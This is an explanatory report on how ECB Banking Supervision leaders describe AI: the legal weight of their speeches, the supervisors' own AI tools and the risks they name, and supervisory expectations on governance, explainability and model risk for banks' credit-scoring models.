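# What the leaders of ECB Banking Supervision say about artificial intelligence

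## Who speaks for ECB Banking Supervision and what their words bind

ECB Banking Supervision is the arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) that directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and other participating countries, a little over a hundred banking groups. Joint supervisory teams, with staff from the ECB and national authorities, check whether each bank has enough capital and liquid assets, whether its managers have its risks under control, and whether its computer systems could withstand a failure or an attack. National authorities supervise the smaller banks. EU law calls the whole system the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM).

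Since 2023 the leaders of ECB Banking Supervision have often spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), both as users and as overseers. Supervisors now run AI tools on the data and documents that banks send them, and the banks use AI too. The names that recur are Elizabeth McCaul, Claudia Buch, Pedro Machado, Patrick Montagner and Frank Elderson. All five use words like "must", "should" and "expect", but only some of those words are backed by law.

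### The Supervisory Board and the five speakers

The Supervisory Board plans and carries out the ECB's supervisory work. According to the ECB's *Supervisory Board* page, the board meets every three weeks and sends draft decisions to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body. Under the "non-objection procedure", a draft becomes an ECB decision unless the Governing Council objects within a set time.

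The Board has a Chair, a Vice-Chair who also sits on the ECB's Executive Board, four other ECB representatives, and one member for the supervisor of each participating country. Article 26 of the SSM's founding regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Supervisory board*, requires all of them to act in the interest of the Union as a whole. With 21 countries on the 2026 list, the Board has 27 seats, six of them held by the ECB. Some countries, including Germany, send one person from the supervisory authority and one from the central bank, but the two count as one member in a vote. So none of the five speakers, including the Chair, can impose anything on a bank alone.

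Of these speakers, only McCaul has left the Board. A former consultant at Promontory Financial Group, McCaul joined as an ECB representative in December 2019, according to Capital Link's career profile *Elizabeth McCaul*. In June 2024 the ECB (2024) announced that Machado, Montagner and Sharon Donnery would succeed McCaul and two colleagues, whose terms ended between August and November of that year. McCaul's remarks on AI therefore describe the tools and worries of 2023 and 2024 and may not reflect current policy.

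Machado and Montagner are ECB representatives with non-renewable five-year terms. Buch has chaired the Board since January 2024, also for a single five-year term. Elderson has been Vice-Chair since 24 February 2021 and began a second term in February 2026. According to the European Parliament's *European Central Bank* (2026), that term runs to 14 December 2028, when Elderson's seat on the Executive Board also expires. In September 2026 the ECB's *Supervisory Board* page still listed all four in these posts.

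### What a speech can do, and what it takes to bind a bank

A speech by a Board member is not binding, so the ECB cannot fine a bank for ignoring one. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026) takes personal responsibility for all errors and inaccuracies, a disclaimer that is usual in academic work but that an institution would not include in an order. Articles, interviews and posts on The Supervision Blog, where the ECB publishes short pieces on its supervisory work, are not binding either. In January 2026, the ECB published a post there explaining its priorities for the next three years, which include AI.

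Banks are still right to read these texts closely. The speakers help lead the organisation whose staff examine the banks, and a speech is often the earliest public hint of what those staff will ask about. How much weight a hint deserves depends on what supports it.

ECB guides, such as the July 2025 guide on outsourcing cloud services, are more formal. They set out how the ECB interprets the law and what it regards as good practice. They create no new legal duties, but a bank that departs from them should expect to have to justify doing so.

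The supervisory priorities are the ECB's published work plan for the next three years. They guide the supervisors more than the banks. The ECB says they feed into the planning for each bank, which the joint supervisory teams carry out. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) put resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks first and operational resilience second, and treated banks' AI strategies as a medium to long-term concern. The latest edition, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), came out on 19 November 2026.

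Supervisors' expectations can become binding through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). Once a year supervisors score each bank on its business model, governance and risks. The ECB then sends the bank a binding decision, which can include a capital requirement above the legal minimum and orders to fix particular weaknesses. Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that supervisors found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders in the latest round, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Yet the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements for 2027 "broadly stable", so those findings did not lead to a large increase in required capital across the sector as a whole.

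The remaining two texts are EU law, which applies regardless of what ECB officials say in speeches. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed financial firms' technology risks, including those from suppliers, since January 2025. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks to people. National market surveillance authorities, not the ECB, do most of the enforcing. Machado says the ECB's role is to follow developments and contribute to a subgroup on financial services at the AI Board, which brings the member states together on the Act.

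The part of the AI Act that matters most to banks concerns credit scoring. AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons is high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Lending to companies falls outside that category, and the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for creditworthiness assessment they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm Cobalt. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). So whenever a supervisor invoked the AI Act on credit scoring between 2023 and 2026, these duties did not yet apply.

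A single speech can mix several of these levels, as Machado's of February 2026 does. Machado tells banks that DORA requires them to analyse the risks before they enter a new arrangement with a technology supplier, which is a legal obligation. Shortly before, Machado calls it "important" for banks to rely less on cloud providers' proprietary technology. This is advice in the spirit of the cloud guide, and a bank could have reasons to do otherwise. Machado also demands that banks govern AI as "a core business and risk topic, not as a technology side project". This is the most quotable of the three statements but has the weakest formal basis. The nearest formal text Machado cites is a set of 2021 guidelines on internal governance from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for banks, and these cover the responsibilities of a bank's management in general.

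Machado also announced a more targeted approach to generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code or images. Banks have good reason to take this seriously, because Machado ties it to the priorities for 2026-28, which the Board had already published. Still, no speech sets a deadline, as an actual demand can. In July 2026 the ECB asked banks for action plans against AI-assisted cyberattacks and, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), gave them until 31 October.

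### The missing guide

ECB Watch's *AI Principles*, a newsletter article of October 2025, notes that these instruments did not include a general guide on how banks should use AI. The ECB had issued guidance that summer on machine learning in the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital needs, but the article rightly calls that a narrow topic. It also reports that ECB officials were saying privately that it was only a matter of time before supervisors required every bank to have a written AI policy. This is limited evidence, since it is one writer's report of what unnamed people said.

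No general guide seems to have appeared between then and early December 2026. In February Machado was still referring banks to the ECB's 2024 criteria for digitalisation in general, and said supervisors needed to refine their own assessment methods.

Whether banks are worse off without a guide is debatable. ECB Watch hoped that any guidance the ECB did write would not be too prescriptive, because a credit-scoring system and a customer-service chatbot carry different risks and need different controls. That seems right, but Machado praises the cloud guide for making supervision more consistent and helping to keep the playing field level, and the same reasoning seems to apply to AI. Without a guide, a bank has to work out what its supervisors want from speeches, and two joint supervisory teams could interpret those speeches differently. ECB Watch expected supervisors to assess banks' AI controls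 in the SREP with or without a guide, so it advised banks to study Machado's words.

### The remarks, from 2019 to 2026

In November 2019, before the current speakers' time, the ECB's supervision newsletter carried an unsigned article, *Bringing artificial intelligence to banking supervision*, about the supervisors' own use of AI rather than the banks'. Its examples are modest: a program that predicts bad loans from economic indicators and bank data, another that finds liquidity problems without human labelling, and software that summarises audit reports. The ECB had just set up a "SupTech Hub" to try out such tools (suptech is short for supervisory technology). The article warns that some of these computations are hard to understand, and that supervisors remain responsible for their work even when a computer does part of it. Later speakers have repeatedly made that last point and extended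 it to the banks.

The main remarks since then are these:

- September 2023: McCaul, at the Supervision Innovators Conference, on people and technology in supervision.
- February 2024: McCaul, in an article for the French journal *Revue Banque*, on AI in supervision.
- 22 March 2024: Buch (2024), in *Digital finance*, at a Bundesbank symposium in Frankfurt, on risk and resilience in digital finance.
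- October 2025: Machado, on principles for the use of AI and, at the SSM Conference on Digitalisation on 16 October, on digital change and stability.
- 3 February 2026: Montagner (2026), in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, at a FinTech conference in Brussels, on the ECB's approach to digital transformation.
- 24 February 2026: Machado, at KPMG's RiskTech Conference in Frankfurt, on how banks adopt and govern AI.
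- 2026: Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, at the Goldman Sachs European Financials Conference, on operational resilience.
- 22 September 2026: Buch, in the ECB's *Digital innovation* (2026), a keynote to the Foreign Bankers' Association of the Netherlands in Amsterdam, on digital innovation and banks' business models.
- 9 November 2026: Buch, in an exchange of views with the Eurogroup (the finance ministers of the euro area), on the state of the banks, digital innovation and AI.

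### How many banks use AI

Nearly all the recent speeches on AI rely on the claim that banks already use it widely, and the speakers cite two sets of figures. In February 2026 Machado said that more than 85% of large supervised banks use AI "in some form", citing the ECB's annual data collection on innovative technologies. In Amsterdam in September, Buch said that more than 90% use AI tools and that 85% use generative AI. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the paper for the November meeting with the Eurogroup, repeats both of Buch's figures.

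Machado's figure of 85% covers all AI, including the statistical models that banks have used for years to catch fraud, while Buch's covers only generative AI, so the two figures don't show that adoption stood still between February and September. Machado's "more than 85%" is easier to compare with the "more than 90%" in the Eurogroup paper, although the wording differs a little and both numbers are minimums. The group has a little over a hundred banks, so the apparent rise amounts to five or six of them. The Eurogroup paper describes the share as "virtually all banks" in its main text and gives the 90% in a footnote. That is a generous rounding, since up to ten or so banks could be using no AI at all.

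A bigger problem is that these are counts of banks, and a bank counts as a user however little AI it uses. A bank whose lawyers summarise contracts with a chatbot adds as much to the total as one that runs every consumer loan application through a machine-learning model. Machado may well be right to argue that AI in banking has moved "from experimentation to materiality", and that what matters is how deeply banks have built it into their operations. In support, Machado lists the kinds of work for which banks now use AI, from coding to customer support, but gives no figure for how much of that work AI does.

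## The supervisors' own AI tools and the limits set on them

The ECB's leaders described their own AI tools well before they said much about the banks' AI. McCaul argued for these tools in two speeches and an article between September 2023 and September 2024. Machado discussed them in Lisbon in October 2025 and said much more about the risks than McCaul had.

### McCaul's case for suptech

Supervisors started work on their first supervisory technology (suptech) tools in 2020, and by 2023 they had many separate programs. McCaul (2023), in *Technology, data and innovation*, proposed a single "cockpit", a screen where supervisors could open most of these programs, receive alerts about a bank and search the data with the help of AI. McCaul compared it to a smartphone, which is simple to use despite the complicated technology inside.

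The speech's best argument is an example from earlier that year, when supervisors around the world wanted to know how much banks stood to lose on their "held-to-maturity" bonds. A bank means to keep these bonds until the issuer repays them, so it does not have to book a loss when their market price falls. Supervisors had to collect the figures specially, and McCaul imagined a system in which they would already have them. This is a good reason to keep data in one place, but an ordinary database would do that without AI.

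McCaul (2024) makes the case for AI itself more clearly in the *Revue Banque* article, *From data to decisions*. Supervisors have more and more data to get through, and software that sorts it leaves them more time for analysis and judgement. McCaul also expected supervisors who use AI to understand the banks' AI better. That is probably true up to a point, but using a translation tool every day will not teach a supervisor much about credit scoring.

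*The future of European banking supervision* (McCaul, September 2024) presents a technology strategy for 2024-28 through an imaginary supervisor called Pete, short for "people" and "technology". Pete uses the cockpit to navigate his tasks, asks a chatbot about supervisory documents and gets AI suggestions for his drafts. If he gets stuck, he can ask a "suptech champion", a colleague with special training. There were already 45 of these champions in 17 national authorities. Pete and his colleagues still review the work and take the final decisions. McCaul had similarly said a year earlier that supervisors should stay "in the driver's seat".

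The cockpit was an idea in 2023 and a plan in 2024, and Machado said in October 2025 that the ECB was still building it.

### What each tool does

Machado (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, went through the main tools one by one, at an event on ethics held by Portugal's central bank. Together with McCaul's descriptions, the speech gives this list:

- **Agora** is a "data lake", a shared store that lets supervisors combine sets of figures without copying them from one system to another.
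- **Athena** searches, translates and summarises supervisory documents, and shows its sources. **AthenaGPT** is a chatbot version that draws on several collections of documents at once.
- **Navi** draws diagrams of who owns and who funds the companies in a banking group.
- **Heimdall** is for "fit and proper" assessments, in which supervisors decide whether someone is suitable to help run a bank. It translates the questionnaires and highlights passages for a supervisor to look at.
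- **Medusa** brings together findings (the weaknesses that supervisors identify) and measures (what they tell the bank to do about them). McCaul also wanted it to help with drafting and with comparing one case with another.
- **Delphi** shows market indicators alongside news and social media, as an early warning of trouble at a bank.
- **Virtual Lab** is a cloud workspace where supervisors and data scientists share code and build new tools.

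Not all of these tools are AI in the current sense, since a data store and a program that draws diagrams can work without it. It is also hard to tell from the speeches how finished each tool is. In December 2025, Buch (2025) said in *Evidence-based supervision* that the ECB was "developing" Athena and "setting up" a virtual lab, though McCaul had described both as working tools almost two years earlier. Buch may have meant new versions.

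### A question to Agora, step by step

Supervisors have needed some knowledge of programming to get figures out of Agora. In February 2024 McCaul described how generative AI could remove that need by translating plain-English questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The ECB was testing this by September 2024, and in October 2025 Machado said it would arrive "soon". Neither speaker explained how the ECB checks the translation, but any such system has to follow roughly the same steps.

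A supervisor who wants to repeat the 2023 exercise might type, "Which banks have unrealised losses on held-to-maturity bonds above 10% of their capital?"

The language model first has to make the question exact by selecting a date, the right table of bonds and a meaning for "capital", since banks report several kinds. The strictest, Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), is mostly shareholders' money, while total capital also includes some long-term debt. An imaginary bank might value its bonds at €20 billion in its accounts when the market would pay only €18.2 billion, an unrealised loss of €1.8 billion. If the model uses the bank's CET1 of €15 billion, the loss is 12% of capital and the bank is on the list. If it uses the bank's total capital of €20 billion, the loss is 9% and the bank is not on the list.

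The database then runs the query. Either version works without an error message and returns real figures, not ones a chatbot made up. The figures can also be wrong if a bank has filed an incorrect number, and a bank that has filed nothing may be missing from the results.

Last, the supervisor checks the list. Someone who reads SQL can see from the query which kind of capital it uses. The feature is meant for people who don't read SQL, and they will need to see the definition and the date in words on the screen. Machado promised replies that would be "reliable" and "explainable", and here that would mean showing "total capital" next to the result. If the screen doesn't show this, the joint supervisory team for the missing bank might still notice the omission, because it knows the bank's bond holdings. The bank itself has no reason to object to being left off, though it would soon object if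 a supervisor wrongly put it on the list.

### What the usage figures measure

In February 2024 McCaul reported 14 applications and platforms, developed over three years, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and the national authorities. During 2023, supervisors had also suggested more than 40 uses for generative AI. That September she said the ECB had expected around 200 people to use Agora, but more than 1,200 already did and had made more than 1.6 million queries. Around 4,000 people were using Virtual Lab.

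Supervisors do use these tools, but the figures don't measure whether the answers were right or whether supervision improved. A query that used the wrong definition of capital, for example, would still be counted. The Agora total works out at over 1,300 queries per user, so automatic scripts probably ran many of them.

Machado said the main gain so far was quality, because supervisors can read more and connect more sources. This is plausible, but Machado gave no measurement of it. The ECB has measured changes in speed. According to its *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), the average fit-and-proper assessment took 109 days in 2023 and 97 in 2024. These assessments make up more than half of all ECB decisions, so the saving matters. The ECB credits "digital tools" together with a fast-track procedure, but does not say how much each contributed. The effect of technology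 is also hard to isolate for on-site investigations, in which a team examines a bank in depth. Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova (2026) report in *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* that the average time from start to final report fell from 33 weeks to 29. New technology was one cause, but the ECB had also simplified its procedures.

Neither McCaul nor Machado cites an evaluation of any tool's accuracy. Experts could test Heimdall by marking the important passages in a few hundred old questionnaires and counting how many the software missed. The ECB has already tested AI on other texts. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* describes a May 2026 study that compared GPT-based models with dictionary-based methods, which look for words from a fixed list, on the ECB's own Financial Stability Reviews from 2004 to 2025. The GPT-based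 models picked out risks more precisely. That is encouraging, but a bank's paperwork is likely to be messier than these carefully edited reports.

Testing whether supervision has improved is harder. Supervisory methods can be studied: Starling Insights' *The Value of On-Site Supervision* (2026) notes that ECB researchers have compared on-site inspections with desk-based reviews. But in December 2025 Buch was still asking an audience of researchers how to measure supervisory effectiveness, with or without AI.

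### Machado's five risks

In Lisbon Machado named five risks in the supervisors' own use of AI and gave a countermeasure for each.

The first is that language models can write fluent, confident answers that are wrong, which Machado called "outright dangerous" in supervision. The ECB therefore ties the tools to authoritative sources, so that supervisors can reach the evidence in one click, and keeps human judgement at the centre of anything that materially affects a bank. The links should help supervisors catch an invented rule or a misquoted figure, but they are less useful against omissions. A supervisor could check every source in a summary, find them all correct, and still miss a worrying paragraph that the software left out.

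Another risk is that people who routinely accept AI output may in time lose the ability to challenge it. Machado's remedies are training, places to experiment safely, and a culture in which colleagues question each other. McCaul had already said that almost 3,000 colleagues had been trained in innovation and digital topics. But people can learn to use the tools and still lose the ability to work without them. Having supervisors assess some cases without AI would be a more direct remedy, but it would use up some of the time the tools save.

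Machado was firmest on opacity, saying that explainability "is not optional" and that a tool's reasoning must always be accessible. McCaul had given a similar warning about "black box" technology in 2024. The requirement also has a legal basis, since the ECB has to set out the facts and reasons behind its decisions, and a flag from software would not be enough. How realistic the requirement is depends on the tool. Athena can show the page it drew on, and Delphi can show which indicator moved. A language model can also generate reasons for its answer, but these may not match how it produced the answer, so a supervisor is better off checking the evidence than relying on the model's explanation.

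Machado said briefly that attackers can use AI too, for deepfakes and for messages tailored to one person, so the ECB is strengthening its monitoring and its response to incidents. The speech does not mention that the supervisors' own tools increase the potential damage from a breach. Agora puts confidential data on many banks in one place, and plain-English queries would make that data easier to search for anyone who got in with a stolen password. Buch did say in December that clear rules on access rights were essential.

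The last risk is "AI talking to AI". Banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors, and supervisors increasingly use AI to review it, so a real problem could pass through both without any person seeing it. Machado's countermeasures are to sample raw data, compare the bank's account with independent indicators, and question "anything that looks too neat". The first two are the best on the list because they don't depend on the bank's text. The third will get weaker as AI makes every report look neat, including those from well-run banks.

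### Why "in the loop" is not enough

A human "in the loop" has to approve a machine's output before it takes effect. For outputs that affect banks, Machado wanted human understanding and judgement to be at the heart of the process, "not merely 'in the loop'". The skills risk helps to explain why, since a person can approve a draft without understanding it and will probably read less carefully after approving many good ones.

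Machado's other reason is that supervision has no "well-defined target function", meaning no single number that a computer could maximise. A chess program has one, because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Supervisors have no such result to go by when they judge whether a bank's board is good at challenging its chief executive, and they may not learn for years whether they were right. Somebody has to think the case through, because there is no quick feedback to show that the software is wrong.

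Checking thirty sources at two minutes each takes an hour, and the ECB is trying to save time. Machado says supervisors should put the time they save into better analysis. But the ECB's December 2025 report says it is exploring generative AI partly to reduce decision-making time, and an hour spent on more analysis does not make a decision faster. Investigation reports were also 20% shorter on average in 2026 than the year before, and Mercier and colleagues say a new approach to sampling can, in several cases, mean fewer data requests to banks. Cutting unnecessary requests is sensible, but sampling raw data is one of the better protections against AI systems processing each other's output, and a supervisor in a hurry may be tempted to do less of it.

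One of Machado's safeguards should be more reliable because a busy supervisor can't skip it. Every AI use case, even a prototype in Virtual Lab, must pass an internal risk assessment before anyone may use it. That assessment can't catch a mistake in a particular case, so the daily checking still matters, and it may get harder. Grant Thornton's *Responsible AI in Banking*, a consultancy's account of its own conference, mentions ECB investment in agentic AI, which carries out several steps by itself. A person who sees only the end result then has more steps to check.

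### Two criticisms from ECB Watch

ECB Watch welcomed the Lisbon speech but noted that the five risks in it did not include bias, a central concern of the AI Act. The newsletter said the omission might be excusable if bias does not matter for the particular tools the ECB uses.

That seems right for some of the tools, since it is hard to see how a diagram of share ownership could discriminate. Heimdall, however, helps to assess people. If it translated some languages worse than others, or highlighted more passages in some candidates' questionnaires, those candidates could face more questions for no good reason. Delphi could have a similar problem with banks, because a bank that gets more press coverage will produce more signals. There is no evidence that either tool does this, but the risk is real enough to belong on the list.

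Four months later, in February 2026, Machado did raise bias when talking about the banks, saying that historical data can contain structural biases. These become a prudential issue (one that affects a bank's safety), Machado said, if they lead the bank to underestimate risk. The same reasoning applies to supervisors, because a tool that draws their attention to the wrong banks is unfair to those banks and leaves less attention for the ones that need it.

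ECB Watch's other criticism is about jobs. It understood Machado to say, in Lisbon and in an interview, that AI would not replace staff, and found this a little at odds with the ECB's wider message that banks should digitalise to cut costs. But in the Lisbon text, Machado said that AI does not replace human judgement, and made no promise about the number of jobs. It was McCaul who wrote in 2024 that the tools "are not intended to replace supervisors".

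There need not be a contradiction. A public authority with a fixed budget and a growing workload can use the time it saves to do more, while a bank has shareholders who may prefer lower costs. But Machado wants experienced people to stay because somebody has to be able to tell when the software is wrong, and banks need such people too. Machado's speech gives most reason to worry about a bank that cuts costs by automating a process and then letting go of everyone who understood it.

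### Old data and new risks

Buch says that many analytical tools rely on past data, so they may become less useful just when conditions change and supervisors most need to look ahead. Buch calls this the "risk assessment paradox", and it would remain even if every tool worked as intended. The December speech gives trade as an example. Uncertainty over tariffs had risen sharply but had so far had little effect on banks' credit losses, so a model trained on those losses would have shown little increase in risk.

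Buch advises using several kinds of analysis, comparing the results and applying judgement. Comparison helps only if the methods really differ. Gabi, another of the ECB's tools, can produce large numbers of regression models, which estimate how one quantity moves with others. If these models are all fitted to data from the same twenty calm years, they may all give the same wrong answer. The reverse stress test that Buch announced for 2026 deals with this problem better. Supervisors set the loss of capital in advance, and each bank has to work out what geopolitical events could cause it. This makes people imagine events that are not in the data.

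Human judgement has the same weakness as the models. In September 2025, Buch (2025) warned in *Financial stability, supervision and regulation* that "we tend to extrapolate from the recent past" and to underestimate the weaknesses that have built up. Buch was arguing against looser regulation, but the remark also applies to supervisors who check an AI tool's output. If they extrapolate from the recent past as the tool does, they will miss most of the errors this causes.

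The newest use of AI in the speeches and the press is comparing findings and supervisory measures across the system. iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), an article on a Greek news site, reported in September 2026 that the SSM was turning to AI for this. McCaul had planned something similar for Medusa two years earlier. The benefit is fairness, since two banks with the same weakness should get the same treatment whichever team supervises them. Machado also listed consistency among the gains from AI. But when a team is the first to spot a new kind of risk, its finding will not resemble anything in the records. If the software marks the finding as an outlier, a supervisor short of time could easily tone it down to match the others.

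## What banks are asked to do about explainability, accountability and model risk

Supervisors use AI tools for advice and leave the decisions to people. Some banks go further and let AI approve or reject small consumer loans without anyone looking at the application. In Frankfurt in February 2026, Machado described what supervisors want a bank to have in place before and after it starts to rely on a model. An imaginary bank can illustrate these general demands. It has trained a machine-learning model on its past loans to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default.

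### What thirteen banks told the supervisors

Machado draws on workshops that supervisors held between May and August 2025. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), 13 banks from nine countries took part. Ten used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. Supervisors sent each bank questions, met with it for three or four hours, and issued no findings against individual banks afterwards.

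Many of the banks were confident that they could benefit from AI and manage its risks prudently, because they had long experience of building and checking risk models. Machado agrees that this experience is "a real asset". But the slides contain what the banks reported about themselves, with a note that this is not a supervisory assessment, and a bank has little reason to volunteer a weakness to its supervisor.

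*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), the newsletter article published with the slides, warns against generalising from such a small sample to the whole sector. For credit scoring, though, the sample covers most of the relevant banks. According to the slides, the ten banks were about 67% of the supervised banks with such a system in use, which implies a total of about 15. For fraud detection, the ten were about 26%, which implies a total of about 38.

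For credit scoring, the banks mainly used fairly conventional models based on decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. None used generative AI for it, and they gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons.

### Who answers for the model

Machado's main complaint about governance is that banks often split ownership of AI among IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions, without a clear framework for who is responsible for what.

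In the imaginary bank, IT might be asked to change the income field in the customer database from yearly to monthly figures. The model then reads a yearly salary of €36,000 as €3,000 and starts to reject good applicants. The data scientists haven't touched the model, the lending department follows its scores, and the risk department approved it last spring. They have all done their jobs, but nobody is responsible for stopping the model.

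Banks normally divide control among "three lines of defence", and Machado cites the EBA's principle that each line's role must be clear. For the scoring model, that means roughly this:

- The first line is the lending department and the people who build models for it. They own the model and answer for the loans they make with it.
- The second line is risk management and compliance. It assesses the model's risks before the bank starts to use it, and challenges the first line's choices.
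- The third line is internal audit, which reviews independently whether the other two are doing their work.
- The management body has ultimate responsibility. It has to make sure that the bank's risk appetite, its statement of how much risk it will accept, covers AI. Senior managers below it need regular reports on how the model is doing, so that they can step in.

This division alone would not have saved the imaginary bank, because three of the bank's four groups could belong to the first line. The bank also has to name someone who can switch the model off. Some of the workshop banks have appointed a Chief AI Officer or given certain staff a veto over new uses of AI. That is a good start, but a veto before launch doesn't help much if problems begin a year later. According to the slides, nobody has yet measured whether the new arrangements work.

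Machado says that AI "does not dilute responsibility" and, if anything, "raises the bar". This is sound as a rule, since the management body remains responsible whatever software the bank uses and can't blame the model afterwards. But it conflicts with Machado's own complaint about fragmented ownership, which can dilute responsibility in practice. The statement also doesn't specify whom a bank should put in charge.

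More detailed guidance on governance may not come soon. The ECB had planned a guide on governance and risk culture, but after receiving more than 1,000 comments it decided to publish a report on good practices in early 2027 instead. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, also says that the EBA is reviewing the guidelines on internal governance that Machado relies on.

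### Old loans as training data

Machado wants supervisors to look "upstream", at the data, and names three concerns: lineage, representativeness and bias.

Data lineage is the record of where a figure came from and how it changed before it reached the model. With a good record, the imaginary bank could trace its sudden rejections to the income field in an afternoon.

Representativeness is harder, because a bank only knows how a loan turned out if it made the loan. Suppose the loan officers used to lend to self-employed people only if they had large savings, and only 2% of those customers defaulted. If the bank never recorded the savings, the model will learn that self-employed people are safe, and the bank will start lending to all of them. Suppose 6% of this wider group default. If the bank loses half the money on each loan that defaults, it expects to lose €1 million on €100 million of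 lending but actually loses €3 million. It has charged too little interest and, if it also uses these estimates to calculate its capital, it holds too little capital.

This is the kind of bias that Machado calls a prudential issue, but not every bias is one. If past loan officers were harsher on one group than its record justified, the model may overestimate that group's risk. The bank then treats people unfairly, perhaps illegally, and loses good customers, but it doesn't take on hidden losses.

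One of the clearest gaps found in the workshops also concerned data. Several banks were considering applying their general data rules to AI, but Singh and colleagues report that only a few said they effectively applied such standards in practice and adjusted them to the needs of AI models. Because the banks were describing themselves, actual practice is unlikely to be better.

### Approving the model

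Machado wants the second line to carry out a "robust" risk assessment before the bank uses an important model, but doesn't list the tests. The ECB's guide to internal models comes closest to a list. The ECB added a section on machine learning to it in July 2025, which its press release says aims to ensure that models that use machine learning are "adequately explainable" and that their performance justifies their complexity (ECB, 2025).

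The ECB (2025) says in its FAQ that the guide covers only models that help determine a bank's capital requirements. It applies to the imaginary bank's model if the bank uses the model's default probabilities to calculate those requirements, but not if the bank uses the model only to accept or reject applicants. The two uses often go together, because a bank that calculates its capital requirements from its own ratings must also use those ratings in its lending.

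A consultancy's summary, iason's *Argo Collection* (2025), describes what the ECB expects before approval:

- The bank examines the data for missing values and possible sources of bias.
- It justifies the choice of inputs in economic terms, and any extra complexity by the improvement in performance.
- People who did not build the model test it on loans that were not in the training data, including loans from a different period.
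- They also check whether the results are stable, since training involves chance and a second run can produce a somewhat different model.
- The bank records every setting, including the starting points of the random number generators, so that somebody else could rebuild the model.
- Staff in all three lines know enough about machine learning to do their part.

The expectation that banks justify a model's added complexity is probably the most useful. If a simple scorecard identifies 70 of every 100 future defaulters and a machine-learning model identifies 71, the bank would have trouble justifying the new model. If the new model identifies 80, the bank would have a much stronger case for using it.

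Under the ECB's guide to internal models, a bank that replaces a mainly traditional capital model with one based mainly on machine learning should normally treat this as a material change, which needs the ECB's permission. The rest of the guide is less binding. Elderson writes that a departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction", and that supervisors should explain how a concern relates to the law and to the bank's actual risks. The ECB updated the guide in June 2026, but Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026) reports that the expectations on machine learning stayed in place.

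### What it takes to explain a score

Machado says explainability is more than technical documentation and requires that decision-makers understand what drives the output. Risk managers must be able to challenge it, internal auditors to review it independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for how the bank uses it.

A loan officer, for example, needs to know if an applicant scored badly because of existing debts, so that the officer can check whether the applicant has recently repaid them. A risk manager needs to see whether the model relies heavily on an odd factor, such as the time of day people apply. An auditor must be able to check this independently of the developers. A senior manager does not need to know the formulas but should know for which customers the model is least reliable.

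*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes the main techniques for explaining a model that is too complex to interpret directly. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. If the model predicts a 4% risk of default for the average applicant and 9% for a particular one, SHAP might attribute 3 percentage points of the difference to debt and 2.5 to a short time in the current job, and subtract 0.5 for savings. LIME scores many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and fits a simple model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as an income of €45,000 instead of €30,000. Applicants will probably find counterfactual explanations the easiest to use.

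These techniques can produce a plausible explanation that misrepresents what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is also no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. So a bank can have several explainability tools and still fail Machado's test. According to iason, the ECB wants banks to check the explainability tools they use for capital models at least once a year.

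Most of the workshop banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. But they did not agree on what explainability means, and some could name the main risk drivers but not explain the process in detail. A bank that says its model is fully explainable may therefore be using a less demanding definition than other banks.

They also differed on what a human "in the loop" does. For larger loans, AI generally supported a person's decision. In some cases, the ECB found that the person's only role was to explain the decision to customers who asked. That may help the customer, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision.

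Staff who can overrule the model are a stronger check, although the guide treats overrides of a capital model as exceptional and requires staff to document them. Frequent overrides may mean that the model is weak, while a complete absence of them could mean that nobody is really checking.

### Whether a bank can control what it cannot explain

Machado concludes that if a bank can't explain why a model behaves as it does, in terms useful for decisions, it "cannot truly control that model".

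One objection is that the imaginary bank could control much of the damage from its model even if nobody could say why one applicant scored 9% and another 7%. It could limit the model to loans under €5,000, test it every month against a simple scorecard, and switch it off if defaults rose above a set level.

Machado's footnote on this point cites a paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who take the objection seriously. The footnote credits the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, but they wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, and it gives only their own views. They agree that supervisors are unlikely to trust results that nobody understands, but suggest that supervisors could allow some complex models that fall short of the normal standard of explainability if these perform "unambiguously and significantly better"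 than simpler ones.

They would attach conditions. The shortfall should be limited, and supervisors should consider how risky the use is. The bank should test often whether the model gives consistent results, monitor its output, and strengthen human oversight. "Circuit breakers" could stop the model automatically in extreme situations. The paper suggests allowing models that determine capital only for certain kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter minimum on the risk weights they produce.

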